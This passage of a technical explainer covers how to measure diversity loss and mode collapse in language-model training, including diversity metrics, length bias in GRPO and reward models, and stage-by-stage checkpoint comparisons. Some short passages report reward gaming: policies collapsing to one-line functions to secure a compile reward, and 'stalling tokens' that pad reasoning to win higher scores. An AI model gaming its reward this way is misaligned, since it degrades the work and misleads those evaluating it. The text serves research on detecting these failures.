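Embedding distance measures how much texts differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the distance between two texts is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A toy embedding could score texts on flavour, preparation and praise. The looping descriptions contain only praise, so each gets $(0,0,1)$. The healthy ones could get $(1,0,0)$, $(0.6,0.8,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The average distance over the six pairs in each set is 0 for the looping set and 0.5 for the healthy one.

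| Measure | Looping | Duplicated | Healthy | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2, each text separately | 0.29 | 1 | 1 | Loops |
| Distinct-2, texts joined | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1 | Both, without telling them apart |
| Self-BLEU | 0 | 1 | 0 | Copies |
| Entropy over distinct texts | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | Copies |
| Effective number of texts | 4 | 1 | 4 | Copies |
| Compression ratio, each text separately | 2.7 | 1 | 1 | Loops |
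| Compression ratio, texts joined | 2.7 | 3.6 | 1 | Both, without telling them apart |
| Mean embedding distance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Copies and paraphrases; loops only if they share a subject |

Self-BLEU and the effective number give the looping set a perfect score, and so does Distinct-2 for the duplicated set when it is computed on each text separately. Anyone monitoring a model therefore needs at least one measure of repetition within an output and one of sameness across outputs. Real text never scores as well as the healthy set, because ordinary phrases such as "a cup of" recur in it. Most of these scores also change with output length.

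### One prompt or many

Researchers can apply the same measure to several outputs from one prompt to see how much they vary, or to outputs from many prompts to see whether the model relies on stock phrases or templates.

Pooling the outputs from all prompts mixes variation within a prompt with variation between prompts. Suppose the merchant samples four descriptions for each of four teas. One model has memorised a single description per tea. Another ignores the name of the tea and writes the same four generic descriptions for every tea. Each pool of 16 texts contains four different descriptions, repeated four times each, so both have an effective number of 4. If the effective number is instead calculated for each tea and then averaged, it is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. The second model's fault is that none of its descriptions fits the tea, which only a comparison between teas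 would reveal.

To measure mode collapse, in the sense of lost alternatives for a given task, researchers need to compare outputs for the same prompt. Published scores often compare outputs across prompts instead. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, for example, compares a model's outputs for different inputs.

### Do the measures agree with each other, or with people?

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compared scores on news summaries by six instruction-tuned models, using 500 articles from each of two collections. The compression ratio correlated moderately to strongly with most scores based on repeated words and phrases, so it can replace them and takes much less computation. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratio. Self-repetition, which counts four-word strings that recur in other outputs, correlated moderately with the other scores.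 The paper recommends reporting compression ratio, Self-BLEU, and self-repetition together with the length of the texts.

BERTScore, an embedding-based similarity score, did badly. On one collection it ranged only from 0.667 to 0.702 across all human and model texts, and cutting the texts to equal length barely changed it. The paper's criteria for a good score included whether it rated journalists' writing as more diverse than model summaries, which is a sensible expectation but not an independent test. The result also covers only this embedding method, and newer ones may do better.

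Human ratings provide an independent test of diversity metrics, but people are unreliable judges of variety. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that raters gave varied sets lower diversity scores when the texts were poor, and that they struggled with sets of more than ten responses. To keep quality from affecting the diversity scores, it had raters score quality first and then told them to ignore it when scoring diversity. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) found that a length-corrected version of Distinct agreed better than the original with crowdsourced diversity scores for groups of dialogue responses.

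Judging outputs one at a time doesn't measure diversity. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, point out that human raters don't notice when a model copies sentences from its training data. They also found that methods that improved quality, such as lowering the temperature, could worsen their combined score for quality and diversity.

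*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a good diversity measure should give no credit for shuffled or nonsensical words, and tests existing measures against ratings from a language model. Self-BLEU fails this requirement badly. If one output is "a smoky black tea with notes of pine" and another is the same words in reverse order, their Self-BLEU is 0, the best possible score, because they have no pair of neighbouring words in common. Diversity scores therefore need to be paired with a quality check.

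### Counting correct solutions before and after RLVR

For some tasks, a program can identify which solution the model found, so there is no need to decide what counts as different wording. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark of such tasks in which every problem has several correct solutions. Its five types of task are colouring a graph so that neighbouring points differ, combining given numbers to reach a target, writing a Python function that returns a factor of each of several numbers, choosing steps to solve an equation, and choosing ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits.

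Their main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, it equals

$$D = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-D}$$

where $N_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of solutions. It gives rare solutions less weight than the exponential of entropy does: shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 come to 1.2 effective solutions by this formula and 1.4 by the other. With a finite sample they count pairs. If six of eight answers are correct and use three solutions four times, once and once, then 12 of the 30 ordered pairs match, so $D = 0.6$ and $N_{\text{eff}} = 2.5$. They calculate $D$ for each problem and then average, so that easy problems with many correct answers don't dominate.

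Counting the different correct solutions in eight samples is a misleading way to measure diversity, because the count rises with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over three solutions. It produces an average of about 0.7 different correct solutions in eight samples. A second model is always right, but uses one solution 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. It averages about 1.2. The second model has the higher count, but its $D$ is only 0.04, compared with 0.67 for the first.

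The main training experiments used three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each run used 384 training problems and 128 separate test problems, sampled 16 answers per prompt at temperature 1, and made eight passes through the training set. The experiments compared GRPO with two variants, using five random seeds for each setting. Dr. GRPO skips the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives successes more weight when they are rare.

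For the 3-billion-parameter model, the diversity of correct solutions fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. With GRPO and Dr. GRPO, $D$ fell by an average across tasks of about 99% for the smallest model and 51–65% for the two larger ones. On the Python task, the 3-billion-parameter model initially solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, that number was as low as 22.

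The smallest model collapsed most completely on the Python task. Before training, eight samples contained 7.99 different texts on average. After each of the five Dr. GRPO runs, all eight samples for any given problem were identical. This collapse did not always bring success, since of two such runs that the paper scores separately, one solved every test problem and the other solved only 17%. During training, 98.5% of the groups of 16 answers were all correct or all wrong and so contributed nothing to the update.

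$D$ can be computed only for problems with at least two correct answers, so the set of problems in the average can change as a model improves. To address this, the team drew 64 new answers per problem on two of the tasks and used only problems with at least two correct answers both before and after training. Dr. GRPO reduced diversity in all 30 runs. This is strong evidence of collapse in small models that give short answers without written reasoning, but less direct evidence about long reasoning traces.

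They also tested seven hosted models without training them. Averaged over tasks and difficulty levels, the effective number of solutions ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the hardest graph problems they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, all 1,024 of its answers were correct, but 95.1% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. If it had used all the valid colourings equally often, about 19% of pairs would have matched. Even with 512 answers per problem on the Python task, the model found on average only one to four of several hundred solutions.

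These figures can't show that reinforcement learning narrowed the hosted models, because nobody outside the companies can run the same test on their earlier checkpoints. The figures also depend on how the task is worded. When the team removed hints about the solution from the equation task, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol found between 0.2 and 0.9 more solutions in eight correct answers.

### Watching for both failures during training

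Benchmarks measure the damage after training, but Washbourne and colleagues wanted a warning during the run. Reward and KL divergence weren't enough because they don't describe what the outputs contain. The team trained ZAYA1-8B without a KL penalty in the reward and allowed outputs of up to 81,920 tokens, long enough for the model to repeat itself many times.

Their main check is a compression test, which divides each output into fixed-length chunks and compresses each chunk's token IDs, the numbers that the tokeniser assigns to tokens. The compressor can refer back to the last 1,024 bytes, so a chunk that repeats recent text shrinks to almost nothing. If any chunk compresses to less than 5% of its original size, the output's reward becomes zero, even if the final answer is correct. Checking each chunk separately detects short loops that an average over the whole output would miss.

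ZAYA1-8B's main training stages calculated an output's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by that average. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, and one of the correct answers gets stuck in a loop. Without the check, the looping answer has an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$, and training makes it more likely. The check sets its reward to zero, which changes its advantage to −1, so training makes it less likely.

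The vocabulary has 262,272 entries, so each token ID takes at least three bytes and the compressor's short memory holds at most about 340 tokens. The test would miss a loop with a longer cycle, because the repeat would look like new text. It also misses fluent outputs that copy one another, because it checks each output separately. Detecting those copies requires a measure such as Self-BLEU or $D$, computed on several outputs to the same prompt.

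Washbourne and colleagues also track a rare-token fraction, the share of an output's tokens whose IDs fall in the top 10% of the tokeniser's range. They report that a rise in this fraction often comes before other signs of failure, though they give no figures for how often. They use it only as an alert, so unlike the compression test, it doesn't affect the reward.

A rise and a fall in the fraction of rare tokens warn of different failures. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, with IDs assigned from most to least frequent, the highest 10% of IDs belong to the rarest tokens and account for about 0.9% of healthy text. This fraction falls towards zero if the policy stops producing rare tokens, and rises to 10% if the policy breaks down and picks tokens uniformly at random. The two failures can also cancel in an average. If 95 outputs out of 100 contain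 no rare tokens and the other five are gibberish with 18% rare tokens each, the average is still 0.9%. Plotting the spread across outputs would show the problem.

The fraction also depends on how the tokeniser numbers its tokens. Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging frequent combinations first, so a high ID usually means a rare token. Some, however, place single characters, including digits, near the end of the list, so a policy that starts writing more numbers could set off a false alarm. Values also aren't comparable between models with different tokenisers. A safer version takes the list of rare tokens from the reference model's output, but this requires generating a large sample once before training.

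## Checking output length before trusting a diversity score

Most diversity measures vary with output length, which reinforcement learning often changes. A model can therefore lose variety while its diversity scores improve.

### A model that learned to write one-line functions

In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem when they trained a model to write Python code that compiles. They started with a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on Python functions shorter than 128 tokens. They checked whether each function's syntax was valid, without running the code. Every function in the training data passed, but only 56% of the starting model's samples did.

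They fine-tuned this model in three ways. The first was REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for a function that compiles and 0 otherwise. The second used the original model's probability for the function as the reward if the function compiled. The third was the distribution-matching method of Khalifa and colleagues, with the original model's distribution over compilable functions as its target.

The 0-or-1 reward quickly raised the share of code that compiled, but the functions became much shorter. Their syntax trees, which a parser builds to represent a program's structure, had fewer nodes, meaning the logic was simpler. Most samples were one-line functions, such as one that only returns a stored value. As expected, the policy trained with the probability reward settled on a single short function, which sets an owner ID. Distribution matching also raised the share of code that compiled, but reduced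 length and tree size only slightly.

Distinct-1 and Self-BLEU improved for the one-line functions, which Korbak and colleagues attributed to the functions' length. They counted style errors per character to keep length from distorting that measure, but they did not adjust the diversity scores for length.

Their frequency-rank plots, based on 1,000 samples from each model, suggested the opposite. They showed a large loss of token diversity with the 0-or-1 reward and an extreme loss with the probability reward, while distribution matching kept a relatively long tail of rare tokens.

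Length also distorts the plots, because 1,000 short functions contain fewer tokens, and so fewer different ones, than 1,000 long functions. The plots therefore probably overstate the loss for the one-line functions, whereas Distinct-1 hides it. The policy that repeats a single function has collapsed so completely that length doesn't matter.

### The same writer at two lengths

Suppose a writer uses 9 different words in a 10-word text and 60 different words in a 100-word text. Distinct-1 is 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second, although the writer's vocabulary and habits are the same. In the longer text, the writer has to reuse words like "the" and "of" and returns to the subject more often.

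The news articles in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* show the same effect in real text. Whole articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.62, where a higher value means more repetition. The first three sentences of the same articles averaged 76 words and had a ratio of 2.37. Someone who ignored length would attribute this difference to the writing becoming more repetitive after the third sentence.

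Diversity scores can differ between sources even when their texts have the same average length. In a second news collection, summaries by journalists and by FlanT5, an instruction-tuned model, both averaged 21 words. FlanT5's summaries had a compression ratio of 2.67, compared with 2.28 for the journalists', so the model's were more repetitive.

Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with length in that study, which seems to contradict the result for code. The results probably differ because one-line functions are much shorter than news summaries. Korbak and colleagues used a version of Self-BLEU that calculates the share of matching strings at each length from one to five tokens, then multiplies the five shares together. Without smoothing, an output with no matching five-token string scores 0. An 8-token output has four such strings and a 60-token output has 56. If each string had a 5% chance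 of appearing in another sample, 81% of the short outputs would score a perfect 0, compared with 6% of the long ones.

### Ways to correct for length

One remedy is to measure diversity in fixed-size windows. Dividing the 100-word text into ten 10-word windows and averaging their scores would again give a value close to 0.9. The moving-average type-token ratio does this with a window that slides along one word at a time. However, a window can't reveal repetition over distances longer than itself. If a model keeps repeating the same 40-word paragraph, a 10-word window may contain no repeated word.

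Another approach draws words at random instead of in order. If word $v$ occurs $c_v$ times in a text of $N$ words, the expected number of different words in a random draw of $m$ words is

$$D_m = \sum_v \left[1 - \binom{N-c_v}{m}\Big/\binom{N}{m}\right]$$

Suppose 50 of the words in the 100-word text occur once and the other ten occur five times each. A random draw of 10 words then contains about 9.2 different words on average, close to the 9 in the short text. The HD-D measure uses this calculation with draws of 42 words, a size its developers chose by experiment, according to *Combining keyphrase extraction and lexical diversity to characterize ideas in publication titles* (2022).

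A third measure, MTLD, is the average length of the stretches of text that keep the ratio of different words to total words at 0.72. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites a study of speech by 20 non-native English speakers in which MTLD was less sensitive to length than simpler ratios when the texts had at least 100 tokens. One-line functions and most tea descriptions are too short to meet that condition, so MTLD is unsuitable for them.

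Truncating every text to a fixed length is simpler. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) cuts news summaries to 20 words, scientific abstracts to 50 and stories to 150 before computing Distinct-n. This equalises lengths only if nearly all the texts are at least as long as the limit.

Truncation can change which model looks least diverse. On one of the two news collections in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, StableLM wrote the longest summaries and had the highest compression ratio of the six models. The table compares StableLM with Llama-2 before and after truncating each article's summaries to the length of the shortest.

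| Model | Average words before the cut | Compression ratio before | Compression ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Llama-2's ratio rose, probably because its summaries tend to open with similar phrases. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, saw this pattern in 20,000 short stories by two language models, whose openings were the part most likely to repeat across prompts. Keeping only the beginnings can therefore make texts look more similar than they are, and it hides any loop that starts after the cut.

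For any measure computed on pooled text, the best correction is to use the same number of tokens from each model, as for a frequency-rank plot. This doesn't fully remove the effect of length, because ten 10-word descriptions contain ten openings and one 100-word description contains only one. If the openings are formulaic, the model with shorter outputs will look less varied. That result may be fair for a catalogue, where customers read every opening, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the text. When measuring how much outputs for the same prompt differ, it is safer to compare only outputs of similar length.

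Length bias does more harm when developers train on a diversity score. Deshpande and colleagues tested DivPO, a method that builds pairs of responses and trains the model to prefer the more diverse one. When they measured diversity with an entropy score on their story data, the preferred responses averaged 50 words shorter than the rejected ones. In the unfiltered pairs, the difference was less than one word. Their own method keeps a pair only if the two responses differ in length by at most five words.

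### Why outputs get shorter

A short output has fewer chances to fail a check. If every line of code has an independent 10% chance of a syntax error, a one-line function compiles 90% of the time and a five-line function 59% of the time. If the code is correct so far, the policy guarantees a reward of 1 by ending the function and risks losing it by writing another line. The token that ends the function therefore has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely.

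A model's outputs can get shorter without losing any of the variety the task allows. Suppose a model writes one-line and five-line functions equally often, and 60% of the samples that compile are one-liners. Discarding the samples that don't compile would reduce the average length from 3 lines to 2.6, and a policy that matched this filtered distribution exactly would have the same average. This may explain the slight shortening under distribution matching. The much larger drop with the 0-or-1 reward is a sign that the model had stopped writing longer functions that compile.

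Rewards based on the probability of each individual string also favour short strings, because an extra token can only lower a string's probability. If each token has probability 0.5, a particular 10-token string is $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely as a particular 20-token string. Ordinary sampling doesn't produce shorter outputs as a result, because there are far more 20-token strings than 10-token ones.

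### Reward models that favour long answers

RLHF has more often lengthened outputs than shortened them. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined why in *A Long Way to Go*, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, PPO and three preference datasets: answers to general questions (WebGPT), technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

They grouped outputs by length into 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each range. The average gain within ranges estimates how much the reward would have risen if lengths had not changed. Suppose the tea merchant's model initially writes 90 short descriptions that score 0.50 and 10 long ones that score 0.80. After training, it writes 10 short ones that score 0.52 and 90 long ones that score 0.82. The average reward rises by 0.26, from 0.53 to 0.79, but only 0.02 of that comes from higher scores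 for descriptions of the same length.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked only at length. For an output of $\ell$ tokens and a target length $L$, it was

$$R(\ell) = 1 - \left|\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right|$$

Each win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which simulated judges, built from OpenAI's models, preferred the trained model's output to the original's.

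| Data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain within length ranges | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Even if the judges favour long answers, that can't explain all of the length-only model's success. On WebGPT, its outputs averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the length-only model from filling space with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive text. Without the penalty, its outputs were longer and won less often.

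The preference data favoured length only slightly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs. The reward models amplified this preference. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and made their most confident predictions where the longer answer was preferred.

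Balancing the data by length worked well on Stack Exchange, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and won 57% of comparisons against ordinary PPO. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

More recent reward models don't all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often five of them preferred correct solutions to school maths problems over incorrect ones. A model based on DeBERTa, an older type of network, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% of the time when it was concise. The other four were more accurate when the correct solution was concise, with the largest gap being 81% for concise solutions against 56% for verbose ones, so their bias seems to have reversed on this kind of task.

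Chat training can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward model increased its average answer on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A variant that rescales rewards according to length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 while answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so a large improvement did not require longer answers.

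Evaluations, like training, need to account for output length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews work on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. In that work, controlling for length raised the benchmark's agreement with rankings based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

### Dividing the update by output length

GRPO can also lengthen outputs when the reward has no length bias at all. In its original form, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each output before averaging over the group. Ignoring PPO's limit on probability changes, the gradient for a group of $G$ outputs is

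$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,1},\ldots,y_{i,t-1})$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of output $y_i$ and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by $|y_i|$ weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. It also weakens the reward on each token of a long correct one.

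Suppose two of four answers are correct, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. The two wrong answers share their first 99 tokens, then one ends with its 100th token and the other continues to 1,000 tokens. Where they split, the policy gives ending and continuing a probability of 0.5 each.

| Wrong answer | Weight per token | Change in logit for ending | Change in logit for continuing |
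|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.0050 | +0.0050 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | +0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Total | | −0.0045 | +0.0045 |

(The changes assume a step size of 1 and leave out the factor $1/G$.) Both answers are equally wrong, yet the update makes the policy more likely to continue. With equal weights per token, the changes would cancel. If the two answers were correct, all the signs would reverse and the update would make the policy more likely to end.

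The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that low accuracy tends to make outputs longer and high accuracy tends to make them shorter. It considers the bias minor in GRPO, where the effects of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and more serious in GSPO, a related algorithm that applies the limit on probability changes to whole outputs.

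Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of by each output's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Outputs grew longer under both algorithms as the reward rose, but under GRPO they kept growing after improvement had slowed. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's. This suggests that dividing by length caused part of the growth, but not all.

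A smaller comparison is consistent with the theory. On 100 school maths problems, *R$^2$PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295 between an early and a later stage of GRPO training, while correct answers stayed at 212. With so few problems, a 5% difference is weak evidence.

PPO code can also divide by output length, although PPO's formula doesn't. Liu and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked, including the widely used libraries TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. Anyone investigating a change in length should therefore check how the software averages the loss, even if the algorithm's formula has no length bias.

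Other ways of averaging have drawbacks too. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group. If two correct answers have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 300 each, the wrong answers supply 75% of the tokens and dominate the update. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) treats this as a bias and also criticizes GRPO's averaging for giving every answer equal weight regardless of length. Dr. GRPO estimates the gradient of the expected reward without the length bias, but its gradients are noisier (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026).

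Dr. GRPO corrects GRPO's length bias, but in experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues it reduced the diversity of correct solutions about as much as GRPO did.

### Telling useful reasoning from padding

Longer reasoning can help a model solve harder problems, so the first check is to compare length with accuracy. If both rise together, some of the extra text is probably useful. If length keeps rising after accuracy levels off, especially among wrong answers, the extra text may be padding or a result of how the software averages the loss.

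A compression test can detect loops but not fluent padding. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes "stalling tokens" as a form of verbosity in reasoning models and cites evidence that some evaluators score longer reasoning steps higher even when the logic is unchanged. One way to look for padding is to train the same model with different length penalties and see how much shorter its outputs can get before accuracy falls.

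Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compared accuracy at different output lengths for three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, allowing outputs of up to 16,000 tokens. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a high-school maths contest. The best policy with a length penalty solved 24.7% of problems using about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the policy with no penalty solved 19.5% using more than 12,000. The pattern was weaker for Qwen3-1.7B, whose unpenalised version did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

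When Nohara and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer to a problem, accuracy kept improving with output length, even where the accuracy of single samples had levelled off or fallen. Among the longest outputs, more samples disagreed with the most frequent answer.

For example, suppose one model's most frequent answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and 90% of its samples on each problem give that answer. A second model, with longer outputs, has the right most frequent answer on 70 problems, but only 70% of its samples on each problem give it. If all other samples are wrong, a single sample is right 54% of the time for the first model and 49% for the second. The second model is worse if you draw one answer but better if you take a majority vote.

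Entropy over final answers would be higher for the second model, but the additional answers are mistakes. So on problems with only one right answer, a rise in this entropy along with length is not evidence that the model has recovered lost variety. On problems with several right answers, a measure that counts only correct ones, such as the $D$ of d'Aliberti and colleagues, avoids treating mistakes as variety.

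## Comparing checkpoints to find where diversity was lost

Diversity measures can show that a finished model's outputs lack variety, but not which training stage caused this. Developers usually train a chat or reasoning model in stages. They begin with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers. Preference tuning often comes next, commonly through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning usually comes last, and people tend to blame it for any loss of variety, sometimes wrongly.

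### The text-davinci-002 mistake

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) reported that text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, was far more confident in particular outputs than the base model. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, although the essay attributed the change to RLHF.

A follow-up post from the research company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The original results did not reproduce, and in some cases RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. These results refuted the explanation for text-davinci-002, but they were weaker evidence for the claim in the post's title, because two commercial models can differ in their training data as well as their training method.

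### How to compare the stages

As with a frequency-rank plot, sample every checkpoint with the same prompts and settings, and record its success rate.

Suppose the tea merchant's base model uses "bergamot" in 5 of every 1,000 descriptions. The rate falls to 1.2 per 1,000 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.9 after preference tuning and 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the first and last checkpoints might blame reinforcement learning for the whole loss, although supervised fine-tuning caused about 90% of it.

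Chat models are trained with a template that puts special markers around each turn. These markers are rare in a base model's training data, so the prompt format can affect the comparison. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites research that found chat templates alone could reduce diversity. Running the chat checkpoints with and without the template shows how much of the difference in diversity comes from the format.

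A late training stage can remove only the variety that earlier stages left. In the merchant's case, reinforcement learning removed 0.1 of the remaining 0.9, which is weak evidence of what it would have done to the base model. Finding out requires a second training run that changes one stage and keeps the others the same.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) uses this design. It fine-tunes models on either diverse or similar example solutions, then gives both groups the same reinforcement learning. To compare their diversity, it samples 32 responses to each of 3,822 questions. Like d'Aliberti and colleagues, it keeps only the questions on which both models gave at least two correct answers, but it also requires those answers to be long enough. It then measures how many pairs of neighbouring words the openings of two correct answers share.

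### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) examined the stages of RLHF separately. They measured how much outputs varied in wording, content and logic (whether they support or contradict one another), both for the same input and across different inputs. In their conference slides, Kirk and Mediratta report that RLHF models were less diverse than supervised ones in both cases, but generalised better.

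This result is compatible with the text-davinci-002 episode. Supervised fine-tuning can remove much of the base model's variety, and RLHF can then remove some of what remains. Comparing the two methods without the base model doesn't reveal the loss from supervised fine-tuning.

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models in a controlled setup and, at each stage, measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from the diversity of finished outputs. Supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two kinds of diversity differently, so which stage does more damage can depend on which kind is measured.

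Other researchers have traced the loss of diversity to different stages of training. In their review of earlier work, Karouzos and colleagues list one study that attributed it to DPO in stories, one by O'Mahony and colleagues that attributed it to the reward stage in creative tasks, and one that attributed it to supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. The models in these studies were trained on different data, which might explain the disagreement.

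### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested this explanation on Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint from every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, drawing 16 outputs per prompt. The checkpoints come from three training routes:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then went through DPO and RLVR.
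- **Instruct** went through the same types of training, but its supervised data came from a wider range of sources and left out the reasoning traces.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between outputs for the same prompt, as a percentage of the base model's value.

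| Route | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Sampling settings can't explain drops this large. All checkpoints used a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0 with stricter truncation. Using the shared settings instead of the recommended ones lowered the base model's diversity by only 11%.

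Instruct's supervised stage raised diversity by 24 points, which the table obscures. It started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore diversity as well as remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) similarly concludes from separate experiments that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency towards collapse, and that whether it raises or lowers diversity depends on the model and the data.

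Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think narrowed because it imitated only two teachers, and they advise drawing examples from more models. Their results are good evidence that the method alone doesn't determine how much diversity is lost, but weaker evidence about the number of teachers, because Instruct also differed in its data format and starting checkpoint. The researchers call for direct tests of changes to the data.

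DPO's effect also depended on the training before it. It removed 37% of the diversity that remained in Instruct but only about 11% of what remained in Think. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity score from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. This drop equals 37% of the base model's diversity, but more than half of it only reversed DPO's increase.

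RL-Zero's 93% looks like strong evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, but most of these runs taught the model little. Their accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 50% to 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The version that trained longest on code did learn, and solved about two thirds of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The diversity of all its HumanEval outputs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Among the solutions that passed the tests, a code-specific measure fell from 0.168 to 0.124. (The base model's few passing solutions may have come from easier problems, so the second comparison is only approximate.)

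### Varied words with the same meaning

On a story-writing task, Olmo 3 Think told more similar stories than its base model but used more varied phrases. The embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Think, while a length-corrected version of Distinct-n rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The base model's very low Distinct-n score might come from repetitive loops, which are common in base models at low temperatures.

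By contrast, the reinforcement learning stage in the Think route slightly raised diversity of meaning on most tasks but reduced diversity of wording on nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning could therefore be responsible for the loss of rare tokens, and supervised fine-tuning for repetitive ideas, in the same model. Karouzos and colleagues did not publish frequency-rank plots, so their data don't show whether the lost wording came from rare tokens.

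They also tested whether reasoning before answering limits the variety of a model's answers, by starting each of Think's responses with an empty reasoning section so that it skipped its reasoning. Diversity rose on all three summarisation collections, from 0.161 to 0.323, from 0.091 to 0.220 and from 0.092 to 0.167, which contradicts their conclusion that it did not recover on any task. The summaries also got worse. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, a language model judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference ones 98% of the time when Think reasoned and 50% when it did not, so some of the extra variety may come from mistakes.

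Skipping the reasoning is only one change people can make at inference time, when they use a finished model, and changing the prompt can work better. The paper nevertheless concludes that diversity collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone".

### Do people prefer typical answers?

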